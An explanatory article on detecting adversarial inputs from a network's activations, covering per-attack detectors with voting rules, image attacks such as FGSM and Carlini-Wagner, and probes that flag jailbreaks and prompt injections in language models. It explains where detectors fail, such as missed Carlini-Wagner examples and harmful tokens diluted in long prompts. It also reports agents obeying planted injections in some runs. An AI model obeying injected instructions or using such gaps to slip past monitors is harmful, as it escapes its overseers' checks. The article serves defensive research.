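# One detector per attack method, with alarms combined by an any, majority or unanimous rule

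## The design and the terms needed to judge it

Small, deliberate changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. One defence leaves the network unchanged and adds a smaller one, called a detector. The detector takes the numbers the first network computes internally as it processes an input, and outputs yes if the input looks like an attack and no otherwise.

In *DLA* (short for dense-layer analysis), Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) proposed building a set of such detectors, one for each known attack method. The paper appeared in 2020 at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy. Every detector runs on every input, and whoever maintains the system decides whether one alarm, a majority or all of them are needed to treat the input as an attack. A human expert then examines the suspect input.

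Their reason for separate detectors is that attack methods differ in approach and complexity, and so influence the network's internal patterns "distinctively". But the same paper's introduction describes the trace that attacks leave as independent of the attack method, which is why they hope to catch attacks nobody has invented yet. Both claims can be partly true if attacks leave a common trace with a method-specific one on top. The more the common trace dominates, the less advantage a set of specialized detectors has over one general detector.

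Sperl and colleagues discussed the choice among the three voting rules in one sentence of the paper and ran no experiment on it. They tested their detectors one at a time, and their pseudo-code for the running system includes only one detector. In the doctoral thesis *Defending Neural Networks with Activation Analysis* (2023), Sperl lists the same three options, then states that the thesis uses a single-detector setup throughout. Most evidence on how these voting rules perform therefore comes from other sets of detectors, whose builders divided them by something other than attack method.

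### What the detectors look for, and where

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong or forbidden output. Sperl and colleagues define it for image classifiers by comparing the network f with a human judge H. They start from an image x that f and H label the same way. A changed image x′ is an adversarial example if it lies within a small distance ε of x and H still gives it the old label but f does not.

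Under that definition, an attempt that fails to fool the network is not an adversarial example, and Sperl and colleagues advise leaving such attempts out. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) instead uses the term for every image that an attack method produces, whether or not it fools the network. The share of attacks caught can therefore be a share of successful attacks in one paper and of all attempts in another.

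The counterparts for language models are jailbreaks and prompt injections. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in a web page or document that the model reads.

The internal numbers, called activations, are the outputs of the network's units. The network passes its input through layers of these units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant and applies a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. In a dense layer, every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer. Sperl and colleagues collect the activations of all dense layers for one input, join them into one sequence and feed that to the detector. The detector doesn't change the guarded network's answer.

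A specialised detector, which Sperl and colleagues call an alarm model, is trained on benign inputs and examples of only one attack method. A pooled detector, which they call a combined alarm model, is trained on examples of all the known methods together. A specialised detector may fail to detect attacks other than the one it was trained on. A cross-attack test checks for this by running a detector trained on one method against examples from another.

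### Five attacks on images

Sperl and colleagues built detectors for five attack methods, and the names recur throughout the literature. The oldest of the five is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, a number that grows as the network with weights θ does worse at giving image x its correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows which direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient and moves each pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. This takes a single backward pass through the network. It works because many tiny changes that all raise the loss add up to a large change in the output. With ε at 0.25, on handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues drove the error rate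 of a simple classifier to 99.9%. Some texts print a minus sign in place of the plus. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that the minus belongs to the targeted version, where the attacker picks a particular wrong label and lowers the loss for that label.

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the basic iterative method (BIM). It takes many small FGSM steps (one brightness level out of 255 in their experiments) and after each step clips every pixel to within ε of its original value.

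Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as the multi-step variant of FGSM, which repeatedly takes a step and projects the result back into the permitted range. They start it from random points inside that range. They tried 100,000 starting points for each of a handful of images and kept reaching similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better.

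*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) is designed to find the smallest change to an image that alters its label. The algorithm treats the borders between classes as flat near the current image, computes the shortest path to the nearest border, moves the image there, and repeats until the label changes. Its changes were about a fifth the size of FGSM's on average, and less than a tenth on two large networks trained on ImageNet photographs.

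The Carlini-Wagner attack (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*) also looks for a small change, but uses numerical optimisation to find it. It minimises the squared distance between the original and altered images plus a penalty that falls until the network scores the attacker's chosen label above all others. The attacker can raise a setting, κ, to require a wider margin and so a more confident mistake.

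FGSM, BIM and PGD form one attack family, a group of methods that build their inputs in a similar way. All three follow the sign of the loss gradient and cap how much any single pixel may change. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner set no such cap and try to keep the total change small, measured as straight-line distance. These two are less alike, since DeepFool follows linear approximations of the classifier and Carlini-Wagner solves an optimisation problem. Sperl separates DeepFool from the gradient-based attacks, but DeepFool also computes gradients of the class scores at every step, so the distinction is less sharp than it sounds. In a set with one detector for each of these five methods, the three detectors from the FGSM family can decide a majority vote if they agree.

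The experiments include a sixth case, the transfer attack, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples against one network and feeds them to another.

The standard forms of these attacks do not account for a detector. Sperl calls this situation gray-box, meaning that the attacker knows everything about the guarded network but nothing about the detector. An informed attacker also knows the detectors and optimises against both them and the network. Good results against a gray-box attacker are weak evidence of good results against an informed one.

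### Counting a detector's errors

A detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways, so four counts describe its performance on a test set. The table uses rates that Sperl and colleagues report for a detector trained and tested on FGSM attacks. The detector protects a small network that sorts colour images from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. The counts apply those rounded rates to 10,000 attacks and 10,000 benign images, the size of the test sets Sperl and colleagues used.

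| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 8,700 | 1,300 | 10,000 |
| Benign | 1,900 | 8,100 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of attack inputs that raise an alarm. In the table, it is 8,700 of 10,000, or 87%. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign inputs that raise an alarm, here 1,900 of 10,000, or 19%. Precision is the share of alarms that come from attack inputs, here 8,700 of 10,600, or 82%.

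F1 combines precision and detection rate in one figure, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 8,700 / (2 × 8,700 + 1,900 + 1,300) ≈ 0.845

The paper gives 0.847; the gap is rounding. (For the same detector Sperl prints a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.82, the reverse of what the counts yield. The two columns look swapped. F1 comes out the same either way.)

F1 is the main score in both works. It ignores the 8,100 benign images that raised no alarm. A detector that raises an alarm on every input scores 0.67 on an even mix of attacks and benign inputs, so 0.67 is a weaker score than it looks. F1 also depends on the proportion of attacks in the test set. If there were five attacks for every benign image, the F1 of the detector in the table would rise from 0.845 to 0.91, even with the same detection and false-alarm rates. Scores from test sets with different proportions of attacks are therefore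 not comparable.

In use, attacks are usually rare, so precision is very low. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) uses a simulated day of traffic on an air force base's computer network, with 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 sessions. At that proportion of attacks, a detector with the rates in the table would catch about 37 of the 43 and raise about 125,000 false alarms, more than 3,000 for each true one. Detection rate and false-alarm rate do not depend on how common attacks are, so they are the better pair for comparing voting rules.

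The false-alarm rate has more than one definition. In the 1998 American evaluation that produced the traffic figures, it was the number of false alarms divided by the number of all sessions. Ulvila and Gaffney define it as the probability of an alarm when there is no intrusion, which matches the definition above. With 43 intrusions among 660,000 sessions, the difference is negligible. On a test set that is half attacks, dividing by all sessions would turn a 19% rate into 9.5%.

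Sperl and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method does not reduce the guarded network's accuracy on benign images. This is true of the labels the network gives, but in their design an alarm calls in a human expert, so at a false-alarm rate of 19%, nearly one benign image in five has to wait for human review.

### At least k of N alarms

The any, majority and unanimous rules differ only in k, the minimum number of alarms they require. Each of the N detectors outputs 1 for an alarm and 0 for none, and the system treats the input as an attack if the outputs add up to at least k.

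- The any rule sets k to 1, so one alarm is enough.
- The majority rule sets k to the smallest whole number above N/2.
- The unanimous rule sets k to N, so every detector must raise an alarm.

With five detectors, the any, majority and unanimous rules require 1, 3 and 5 alarms. With six, they require 1, 4 and 6, because three alarms out of six are not more than half. With two, the majority and unanimous rules both require 2. The original proposal does not name the settings in between, such as two alarms out of five, but a maintainer can use them. Raising the number of alarms required can never increase the detection rate or the false-alarm rate, because any input that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one.

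Other fields already combine detectors with an adjustable vote threshold. *Hardware Fingerprinting for the ARINC 429 Avionic Bus* (2020) describes a way to detect tampering on a data line inside an aircraft. Separate anomaly detectors examine the segments of each transmitted word, and the system flags the word if the number of segments found normal does not exceed a threshold T. With N segments, this requires at least N − T alarms. The detectors are split by signal segment rather than by attack method, but the votes are counted the same way.

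Some authors use the word "unanimity" for the any rule. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) studies seven safeguards around a language model, two of them small detectors that read the model's activations. It describes the stack as working under a "unanimity veto", meaning that a prompt gets through only if all the safeguards admit it. A single objection blocks the prompt, so this is the any rule, with k equal to 1. Under the unanimous rule, k equals N and every detector must raise an alarm to block an attack, so the attack passes if even one stays silent.

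## Building a detector for each attack

All three voting rules count the alarms of detectors that somebody has already trained. Sperl and colleagues describe the training from the position of a maintainer who has the finished network and can read its benign training data. For each attack method, the maintainer repeats five steps:

1. Run the attack on images from every class, using full knowledge of the network's weights, and aim for wrong labels spread evenly over the other classes.
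2. Discard every altered image that the network still labels correctly.
3. Pass the benign images and the remaining adversarial examples through the network. Ignore its labels and record the activations of all dense layers as one sequence per image.
4. Mark each sequence as benign or adversarial and keep them all in a dataset for this attack method alone.
5. Train a binary classifier on that dataset.

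The even spread across labels in step 1 keeps the detector from relying on the label alone. Dense-layer activations also reflect which label the network is about to give. When Sperl and colleagues plotted them, the ten digit classes formed clusters. If most adversarial examples ended up as 8s, a detector could score well by raising an alarm at every 8. An even spread can be hard to get with DeepFool, which produces whichever wrong label is closest, and Sperl and colleagues do not explain how they balanced its results.

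Step 2 keeps failed attempts out of the attack class. When an attempt fails, the network still gives the right label, and its activations may look much like those for a benign image. Labelling such cases as attacks in training would make the detector more likely to raise alarms on normal behaviour.

Sperl and colleagues applied the procedure to MNIST, a collection of 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs. The networks they chose to protect were LeNet and a simpler one called kerasExM for the digits, and kerasExC and a ResNet for the photographs. They made roughly one adversarial example per benign image, which gave each detector about 60,000 training pairs for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10, with 10,000 pairs held back for testing. They trained a specialised detector for each of five attacks on each of the four networks, 20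 in all, and further detectors on transfer attacks.

Every detector for these images is a dense network with hidden layers of 112, 100, 300, 200 and 77 units, trained for ten epochs, or passes through the data. Sperl and colleagues kept this design fixed to show that the method works without tuning. They acknowledge that some detectors underfit, meaning they did not fit even their training data well, so tuning each detector might improve the scores.

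### Two outputs or one

The detector ends in two output units, one for "benign" with score z₀ and one for "attack" with score z₁. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(attack) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁))

The detector raises an alarm when the attack probability is the larger of the two, that is, above 0.5. Sperl presents this as a convenience because the builder doesn't have to choose a threshold, but it also leaves the builder without one to adjust. If a detector raises false alarms on 19% of benign images and the human reviewers can handle only 2%, the builder can only retrain it or require more detectors in the set to raise an alarm before an image is flagged.

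Sperl's alternative is a single output unit that gives one score, with an alarm whenever the score passes a threshold the builder picks. The builder may not need to retrain, because the softmax probability depends only on the difference z₁ − z₀. The builder can use that difference as the score and move the threshold away from zero.

### Results on each detector's own attack

The F1 scores below come from testing each detector on new examples of the attack it was trained on.

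| Protected network | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | PGD | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| kerasExM (MNIST) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| kerasExC (CIFAR-10) | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| ResNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

On digits the detectors are close to perfect, with false-alarm rates of 1% to 3%. They are much weaker on colour photographs, where Carlini-Wagner is the hardest attack to detect for both networks. The detector for it scores 0.73, not far above the 0.67 of a detector that always raises an alarm. For the ResNet, the Carlini-Wagner detector catches 78% of attacks and raises false alarms on 37% of benign images. Sperl and colleagues could have expected this from their plots, where activations for Carlini-Wagner examples overlapped with the benign ones more than those for any other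 attack.

Outside images, the same procedure produced a detector that reached an F1 of 0.96 on film reviews altered by swapping words for similar ones. A detector for speech recordings reached 0.82. It used a different design because recordings of different lengths give activation sequences of different lengths.

The paper and the thesis differ on which error is more common on CIFAR-10. In the paper, Sperl and colleagues report average rates of 22% for false alarms and 16% for missed attacks, and recommend the method for security-sensitive uses because it misses few attacks. In the thesis, Sperl reports 14% and 21%, and recommends further tuning before any such use. The paper's accuracy figures support its error rates. For the ResNet's Carlini-Wagner detector, it lists an accuracy of 70.7%, which fits 78% detection with 37% false alarms. The precision and recall in the thesis would imply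 about 74% on an evenly split test set. False alarms are therefore probably the larger problem, which makes the any rule less attractive.

### Two controls

A detector with a high F1 may have learned something simpler than the effect of an attack. It might react to noise of any kind, for instance, because adversarial examples contain added noise and the benign test images are clean. To test this, Sperl and colleagues added harmless noise, as large as the attack's changes, to benign images and put these images among the benign ones. F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.90 for FGSM on LeNet, from 0.98 to 0.91 for Carlini-Wagner on LeNet, and from 0.82 to 0.79 for FGSM on the ResNet.

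They concluded that the method is robust to noise. The scores do rule out a detector that reacts to noise alone, but F1 understates the damage. If half the test inputs are attacks and the LeNet detector still catches nearly all of them, an F1 of 0.90 means a false-alarm rate of about 23%, up from 2%. A camera that produces grainy pictures could often set off such a detector.

The other control tested whether a detector might simply recognise signs of misclassification, since a network also mislabels some unaltered images. Sperl and colleagues took benign images that the network misclassified, treated them as attacks, and tried to train a detector on them, but could not get one to work. They take this as evidence that adversarial examples leave a trace that ordinary errors do not.

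This evidence is weaker than the noise test. Sperl and colleagues give no figures for it, and the failure may be due to a lack of examples. LeNet's training accuracy of 97.6% leaves only about 1,400 misclassified digits to learn from, compared with 60,000 adversarial ones. The paper lists the ResNet's training accuracy as 100%, which leaves almost none. A more direct check would be to run the finished attack detectors on misclassified benign images and count the alarms. Without that count, the experiment does not establish Sperl and colleagues' claim that the method does not flag such images.

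### Choices left to the builder

**Which layers to read.** Sperl and colleagues read only dense layers. If a network has none, they suggest training a substitute network that does the same task and has dense layers. Sperl also suggests attaching dense layers to the original network or reading all its hidden layers. In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026) do something close to this last option. They turn the whole network's activations and the connections between them into a graph, then train a classifier on it. Most layers look good on easy test data, so a poor choice shows only when the builder compares layers on harder data, such as weak attacks or noisy benign images.

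A builder has to decide how finely to divide the attacks. FGSM, BIM and PGD are variants of one idea, so a builder could train a detector for each or one for all three. If the division is too fine, the detectors will be near copies of each other, and each will perform about as well on the others' attacks as on its own. If it is too coarse, a good average can hide failures on a harder method. For example, a detector for "all attacks that keep the total change small" could have a decent average while missing most Carlini-Wagner examples. Scoring each method separately exposes this. Transfer attacks are hard to assign to a detector because "transfer" describes which network the attacker had access to, and any of the five methods can produce them.

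**Which strengths to include.** The builder has to choose the strength of the training attacks, using settings such as FGSM's ε and Carlini-Wagner's κ. Sperl and colleagues name the software they used to generate their training attacks but not the strengths. Ben Hmida and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 77 of 255 brightness levels, which they call a relatively strong regime. Their detectors, one per attack on CIFAR-10 images, reached F1 scores of 0.97 to 0.99 after training on only 800 benign and 800 adversarial images each.

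Those scores are far above the 0.73 to 0.86 that Sperl and colleagues reported, but the strength of the attacks could explain much of the gap. Ben Hmida and colleagues also used a different detector and did not include Carlini-Wagner. A detector trained only on strong attacks may miss weak ones, which the builder can check by plotting detection rate against attack strength. At low strength, discarding failed attempts leaves only images that were easy to push across a decision boundary, so the builder should also report how many attempts succeeded alongside the plot.

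**How to split the data.** Every adversarial example has an almost identical benign original. If one goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the detector is partly tested on images it has seen. Splitting the original images first and then attacking each part separately avoids this. Sperl and colleagues did so, using the datasets' standard training and test sets, and Ben Hmida and colleagues also split by original input.

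The typical symptom of a bad split is a score that is too good. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) tests a classifier that reads text, not activations, on prompts built from shared templates. With a random split, the classifier scored 100% on every run. When the test consisted mostly of three attack types absent from training, accuracy fell to 75.5%. Part of that drop reflects the harder task of recognising new attacks, but the perfect score already suggested a leak. Leaks can also come from outside the split. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measures how much a released detector's published training data overlaps with the benchmark used to promote it.

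Even with a clean split, the maintainer has only the network's own training images to build detectors from, and a network can behave differently on images it was trained on. In the paper, the ResNet labels 100% of its training images correctly but only 84% of new ones, and its detectors raise false alarms on 22% to 37% of new benign images. kerasExC is 89% accurate on both training and new images, and its detectors raise fewer false alarms, on 16% to 24% of new benign images. The two networks differ in other ways, so this comparison only hints that the accuracy gap contributes to false alarms. Still, a cautious builder would set aside some benign images before training the network and use them to build the detectors.

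### The same steps for a language model

For language models, the usual detector is far simpler than the network above with its five hidden layers. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define the basic version for a prompt of n tokens (words or pieces of words) as

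score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ + b

Here xⱼ is the list of activations at token j in one layer from the middle of the model, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A logistic function turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, and the probe raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold. Because the probe produces a single score, the builder can adjust this threshold, whereas a two-output detector has no threshold to adjust. Kramár and colleagues set the threshold on validation data that shares no prompts with the training or test sets.

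Probes are attractive because they use activations the model already computes, so running them adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, against 8 billion for a separate small language model acting as the classifier. A set with one probe per attack method would therefore still add little computation.

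*BASIS* (2026) trains a separate probe for each of six types of prompt injection, using equal numbers of clean inputs and attacks of that type, though its default detector is one probe trained on all six. Most probes now in use are not divided by attack method. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, train theirs to detect harmful content in an exchange, regardless of which jailbreak produced it.

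Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, give a detailed example of the whole procedure. They ran six open models as agents in a simulated bank, office, chat service and travel agency, and used six attack templates to plant instructions in the files and emails the agents read. They recorded the activations at the last token in every layer just before each agent action, then trained probes on these activations to tell whether the agent had just read an injection.

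Unlike Sperl and colleagues, Kale and Vishwanath label an input as an attack whenever it contains an injection, even if the agent doesn't obey it. Under the template they studied most closely, agents obeyed the injection in just 9% to 30% of runs, so keeping only successful attacks would have discarded most of the data. They report separately how many successful attacks the probe catches.

The controls mattered more than they had for images. In the usual training data, the benign cases are other moments in attacked conversations, before or after the injection. A classifier given no activations, only seven numbers about the conversation such as the step and the length of the text, separated attacks from these cases almost as well as the probes did. Its AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random benign case, was 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on.

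Kale and Vishwanath then tested the probes on two kinds of matched benign input. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A look-alike has the injection's formatting around a harmless notice, and serves the same purpose as the earlier noisy benign images. At a threshold of 0.5, the standard probes raised alarms on a median of 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes. Adding such cases to the training data and switching to a more strongly regularised classifier cut these figures to 17% and 11%. The same classifier trained without the new data still flagged 59% and 95%, so most of the improvement came from the data.

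The choice of layers is less settled. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) finds nine kinds of jailbreak visibly separated from benign prompts in every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, but its evidence is two-dimensional plots, which do not give a detection rate. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations and found that a probe on all layers let through about 1.4% of attacks, while probes on fewer layers let through more. Kale and Vishwanath found validation scores near 1.0 at most layers, so they chose the layer nearest the middle among those almost tied for best.

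A detector for a language model also needs a rule for combining the scores of many tokens, which a detector for fixed-size images does not. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The averaging probe in the formula above missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks in very long prompts, because thousands of harmless tokens diluted the scores of the few harmful ones. Using the highest value of a moving average instead cut the misses on long prompts to 2%, but raised the false alarm rate on harmless multi-turn conversations about security from 8% to 75%.

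Cunningham and colleagues deal with this during training. They average the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token cannot cause an alarm, and give most weight in the loss to the places where the probe's harm scores are highest. The probe can then give a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange. Each change lowered the share of attacks that got through, and using both lowered it most.

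Each specialised probe needs harmless training examples in the style of its own attack. Without them, it may learn the style and raise an alarm whenever an innocent document shares it. Kale and Vishwanath trained with such look-alikes in only one of their six templates. The improved probe raised alarms on 11% of harmless notices in that template, but on 49% of those in two of the other templates.

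## Testing every detector on every attack

Separate detectors are worth training only if a detector for one attack misses some of the others. Sperl and colleagues expected such misses because they assumed that each attack method has a characteristic effect on the activations. Some researchers have since looked for these effects by training classifiers to identify which attack altered an image. The classifiers find differences between attacks, but those differences poorly predict which detectors work on which attacks. Testing each detector on every attack shows more directly which attacks it misses.

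### Naming the attack behind an image

The main experiments on identifying the attack method date from 2021 to 2023. In *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021) attacked three image classifiers with FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. They kept the successful attacks and trained another network to identify the method from the altered image alone. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

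On CIFAR-10 photographs, the network was right 70–78% of the time when all three attacks measured their changes as straight-line distance. When FGSM and DeepFool instead measured the largest change to any pixel, accuracy fell to 50–58%. On MNIST digits, the same switch raised accuracy from 66–78% to at least 99%. So how recognisable an attack is depends on its settings and the images as well as the algorithm.

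Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, added clean images as a separate class. Their attacks were PGD, DeepFool, two versions of Carlini-Wagner, and a patch attack that changes only a small square of the image. Their network identified the right class 57.5% of the time from the altered CIFAR-10 image alone. Accuracy rose to 94.2% when they also gave the network the perturbation, which is the altered image minus the original.

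A defender does not have the original image, so cannot compute the perturbation. Souri and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the clean image, then subtracted the reconstruction from the altered image to estimate the perturbation. With this estimate, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was again 94.2%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 kinds of object instead of ten, accuracy was 85.5%, down from 95.7% with the true perturbation.

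In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) sorted attacks into 17 classes: four attacks at four strengths each, plus a patch attack. Their network identified the class 99.4% of the time from the true perturbation and 55% of the time from the altered image, where guessing would give 6%. It reached 85% from a crude estimate of the perturbation, made by subtracting a JPEG-compressed copy of the altered image from the image itself.

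Because these classes include the attack's strength, naming the right algorithm at the wrong strength counts as an error. When Nicholson and Emanuele added four weaker settings of one PGD attack, accuracy fell to 72% with the JPEG estimate of the perturbation but stayed at 97% with the true perturbation. The attack's signature is in the perturbation, and the image obscures it when the perturbation is small.

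All three experiments used pixels, whereas the detectors in this design use activations. *Unity is strength* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2021) tested ENAD, a system that computes three anomaly scores from the activations at each of several hidden layers, and measured how well each layer's scores separated attacks from benign images. On DenseNet, the middle layers worked best for FGSM on all three image collections, while the last layer seemed to matter most for BIM. For DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, the best layer depended on the image collection.

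FGSM and BIM are closely related, so the difference between them is unexpected. It is a practical reason to train separate detectors when each detector reads only one layer. The reason is weaker for a detector that reads many layers, because training can give weight to whichever layers help.

### Why a signature does not settle the question

Nicholson and Emanuele point out that naming an attack and detecting it are different tasks. In the experiment by Souri and colleagues, the network given only altered CIFAR-10 images identified PGD correctly 73.5% of the time but recognised 12% of clean images as clean.

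A detector can also ignore the features that distinguish attacks from one another. Suppose two numbers summarise the activations, and benign inputs lie close to (0, 0). The table gives three possible positions for attacks A and B, with inputs tightly clustered around each.

| Position of A | Position of B | Can a classifier tell A from B? | Does a detector trained on A catch B? | Can one detector catch both? |
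|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, −1) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an alarm when the first number exceeds 1.5 |
| (3, 0) | (0, 3) | Yes | No | Yes, with an alarm when the sum exceeds 1.5 |
| (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | Yes | No | Yes, with an alarm when the distance from (0, 0) exceeds 1.5 |

A classifier can distinguish attack A from attack B perfectly in every row. In the top row, A and B share a large shift away from benign inputs, so either attack's detector catches both. In the middle row, each detector misses the other attack, but a linear probe trained on both would catch both. When A and B are on opposite sides of the benign inputs, a linear probe fails, so the pooled detector needs a curved boundary.

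High accuracy at naming attacks therefore doesn't establish whether five detectors are needed or one is enough. A cross-attack test can show whether the existing detectors detect each other's attacks. If they don't, a pooled detector might still detect all of them, but a separate comparison is needed to establish that.

### Recovering detection rates from the 2019 results

A cross-attack table has one row for each detector and one column for each attack. The diagonal cells hold each detector's result on the attack it was trained on, and the other cells hold its results on the remaining attacks. The detector trained on attack A may catch attack B even if the detector trained on B misses A, so each pair of attacks needs two cells.

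The appendix to the 2019 preprint by Sperl and colleagues contains a table of this kind for each of their four image networks. Each cell gives an accuracy and an F1 score, which together determine the detection rate if the test set is balanced.

Take n attacks and n benign inputs, and let d be the detection rate. With accuracy a, the detector makes 2n(1 − a) errors, counting missed attacks and false alarms together. It catches nd attacks, so its F1 score f is

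f = 2nd / (2nd + 2n(1 − a)) = d / (d + 1 − a)

Solving for d gives

d = f(1 − a) / (1 − f)

The false-alarm rate is then 1 + d − 2a.

For example, the FGSM detector for the CIFAR-10 network kerasExC scores a = 0.589 and f = 0.470 on Carlini-Wagner examples. These scores give a detection rate of 0.470 × 0.411 / 0.530, or about 36%, and a false-alarm rate of 19%. Sperl and colleagues list the same false-alarm rate for this detector elsewhere in the appendix.

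That agreement is a useful check. A detector faces the same benign images whichever attack is under test, so the recovered false-alarm rate should be the same all along its row. If it varies, the test set is probably unbalanced. With attacks making up a share π of the test set, the formula becomes

d = f(1 − a) / (2π(1 − f))

The correction matters for the column that mixes all the attacks, where the balanced formula gives the kerasExC FGSM detector an impossible detection rate of 127%. Rounding can also distort the recovered rate. When a and f are both near 0.99, as they often are for digits, an error in the fourth decimal place can move the rate by up to ten percentage points.

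For kerasExC, the recovered detection rates are as follows, with the published false-alarm rates in the last column.

| Detector trained on | FGSM | BIM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87% | 86% | 87% | 86% | 36% | 19% |
| BIM | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% | 32% | 16% |
| PGD | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 34% | 17% |
| DeepFool | 86% | 87% | 87% | 87% | 30% | 16% |
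| Carlini-Wagner | 64% | 57% | 59% | 56% | 72% | 24% |

### Four interchangeable detectors and one exception

The detectors for FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool are nearly interchangeable, so training four instead of one added almost no coverage. Each catches 85% to 87% of the examples from all four attacks, and the DeepFool detector catches slightly more PGD examples than the PGD detector does.

DeepFool's place in this group is surprising, because grouping the attacks by how they limit the change to an image would have put it with Carlini-Wagner. The unreported attack strengths may have contributed to this result, but how much is unclear.

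Carlini-Wagner differs from the other attacks. Its own detector catches 72% of its examples, and the other four catch 30% to 36%. Those four also raise alarms on 16% to 19% of benign images, so about half of their detection rate on Carlini-Wagner is just their false-alarm rate.

Coverage is better in the other direction, where the Carlini-Wagner detector catches 56% to 64% of the other attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 24%.

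The results are similar for the ResNet, the other CIFAR-10 network. Its Carlini-Wagner detector catches 78% of Carlini-Wagner examples, while its other four detectors catch 34% to 38%. The Carlini-Wagner detector also catches about 76% of BIM, PGD and DeepFool examples, but it raises false alarms on 37% of benign images.

Coverage is much more one-sided on the two digit networks, LeNet and kerasExM. The detector trained on Carlini-Wagner, the hardest attack to detect, reaches F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.97 on the other four attacks, while the other detectors catch between 45% and 75% of Carlini-Wagner examples. The Carlini-Wagner detector alone could come close to covering all five attacks on either network.

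Transfer attacks are another exception for kerasExC. About 52% of their test set seems to have been attacks. With a correction for this, the five detectors catch roughly 35% to 48% of the transferred examples, while a detector trained on them catches about 78%, with a false-alarm rate of about 38%. For the ResNet, however, the Carlini-Wagner detector has a higher F1 score on transfer attacks (0.75) than the detector trained on them (0.67), so the detector trained on an attack is not always the best at detecting it.

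Sperl and colleagues take these results as support for their claim about future attacks. They report averages in the main text, where the exception isn't visible. Averaged over all the attacks, the five kerasExC detectors have F1 scores of 0.63 to 0.74. For Carlini-Wagner examples, the average F1 score across the detectors is 0.50, below the 0.67 that a detector would get by always raising an alarm.

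If Carlini-Wagner had appeared after the other four detectors were in use, each of them would have caught about a third of the photographs it altered. Sperl and colleagues themselves observe that, for the ResNet, only the detector made for Carlini-Wagner can detect it. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the detectors will probably catch a new attack if it affects the activations in a similar way to a known one.

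### Transfer in other detectors

Other detectors transferred easily to new attacks in some tests and failed sharply in others. Craighero and colleagues fitted ENAD to FGSM examples and tested it on BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, using two networks and three image collections. In 15 of the 18 cases, its AUROC was less than eight percentage points below what it achieved when fitted to the attack under test.

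The worst result was for BIM, the attack most closely related to FGSM. On DenseNet with CIFAR-100 photographs, ENAD's AUROC for BIM fell from 99.5 to 60.3. This fits the layer finding, since weights learned from FGSM may be high for the middle layers and too low for the last one.

The activations still contained usable evidence of the attack, because one of ENAD's three component scores, fitted to FGSM and used alone, reached 98.1 in the same setting. Another fell from 98.1 to 31.5, worse than guessing, because it tended to rank BIM examples as more normal than benign images. So whether detection transfers between two attacks depends on the detector as well as the attacks.

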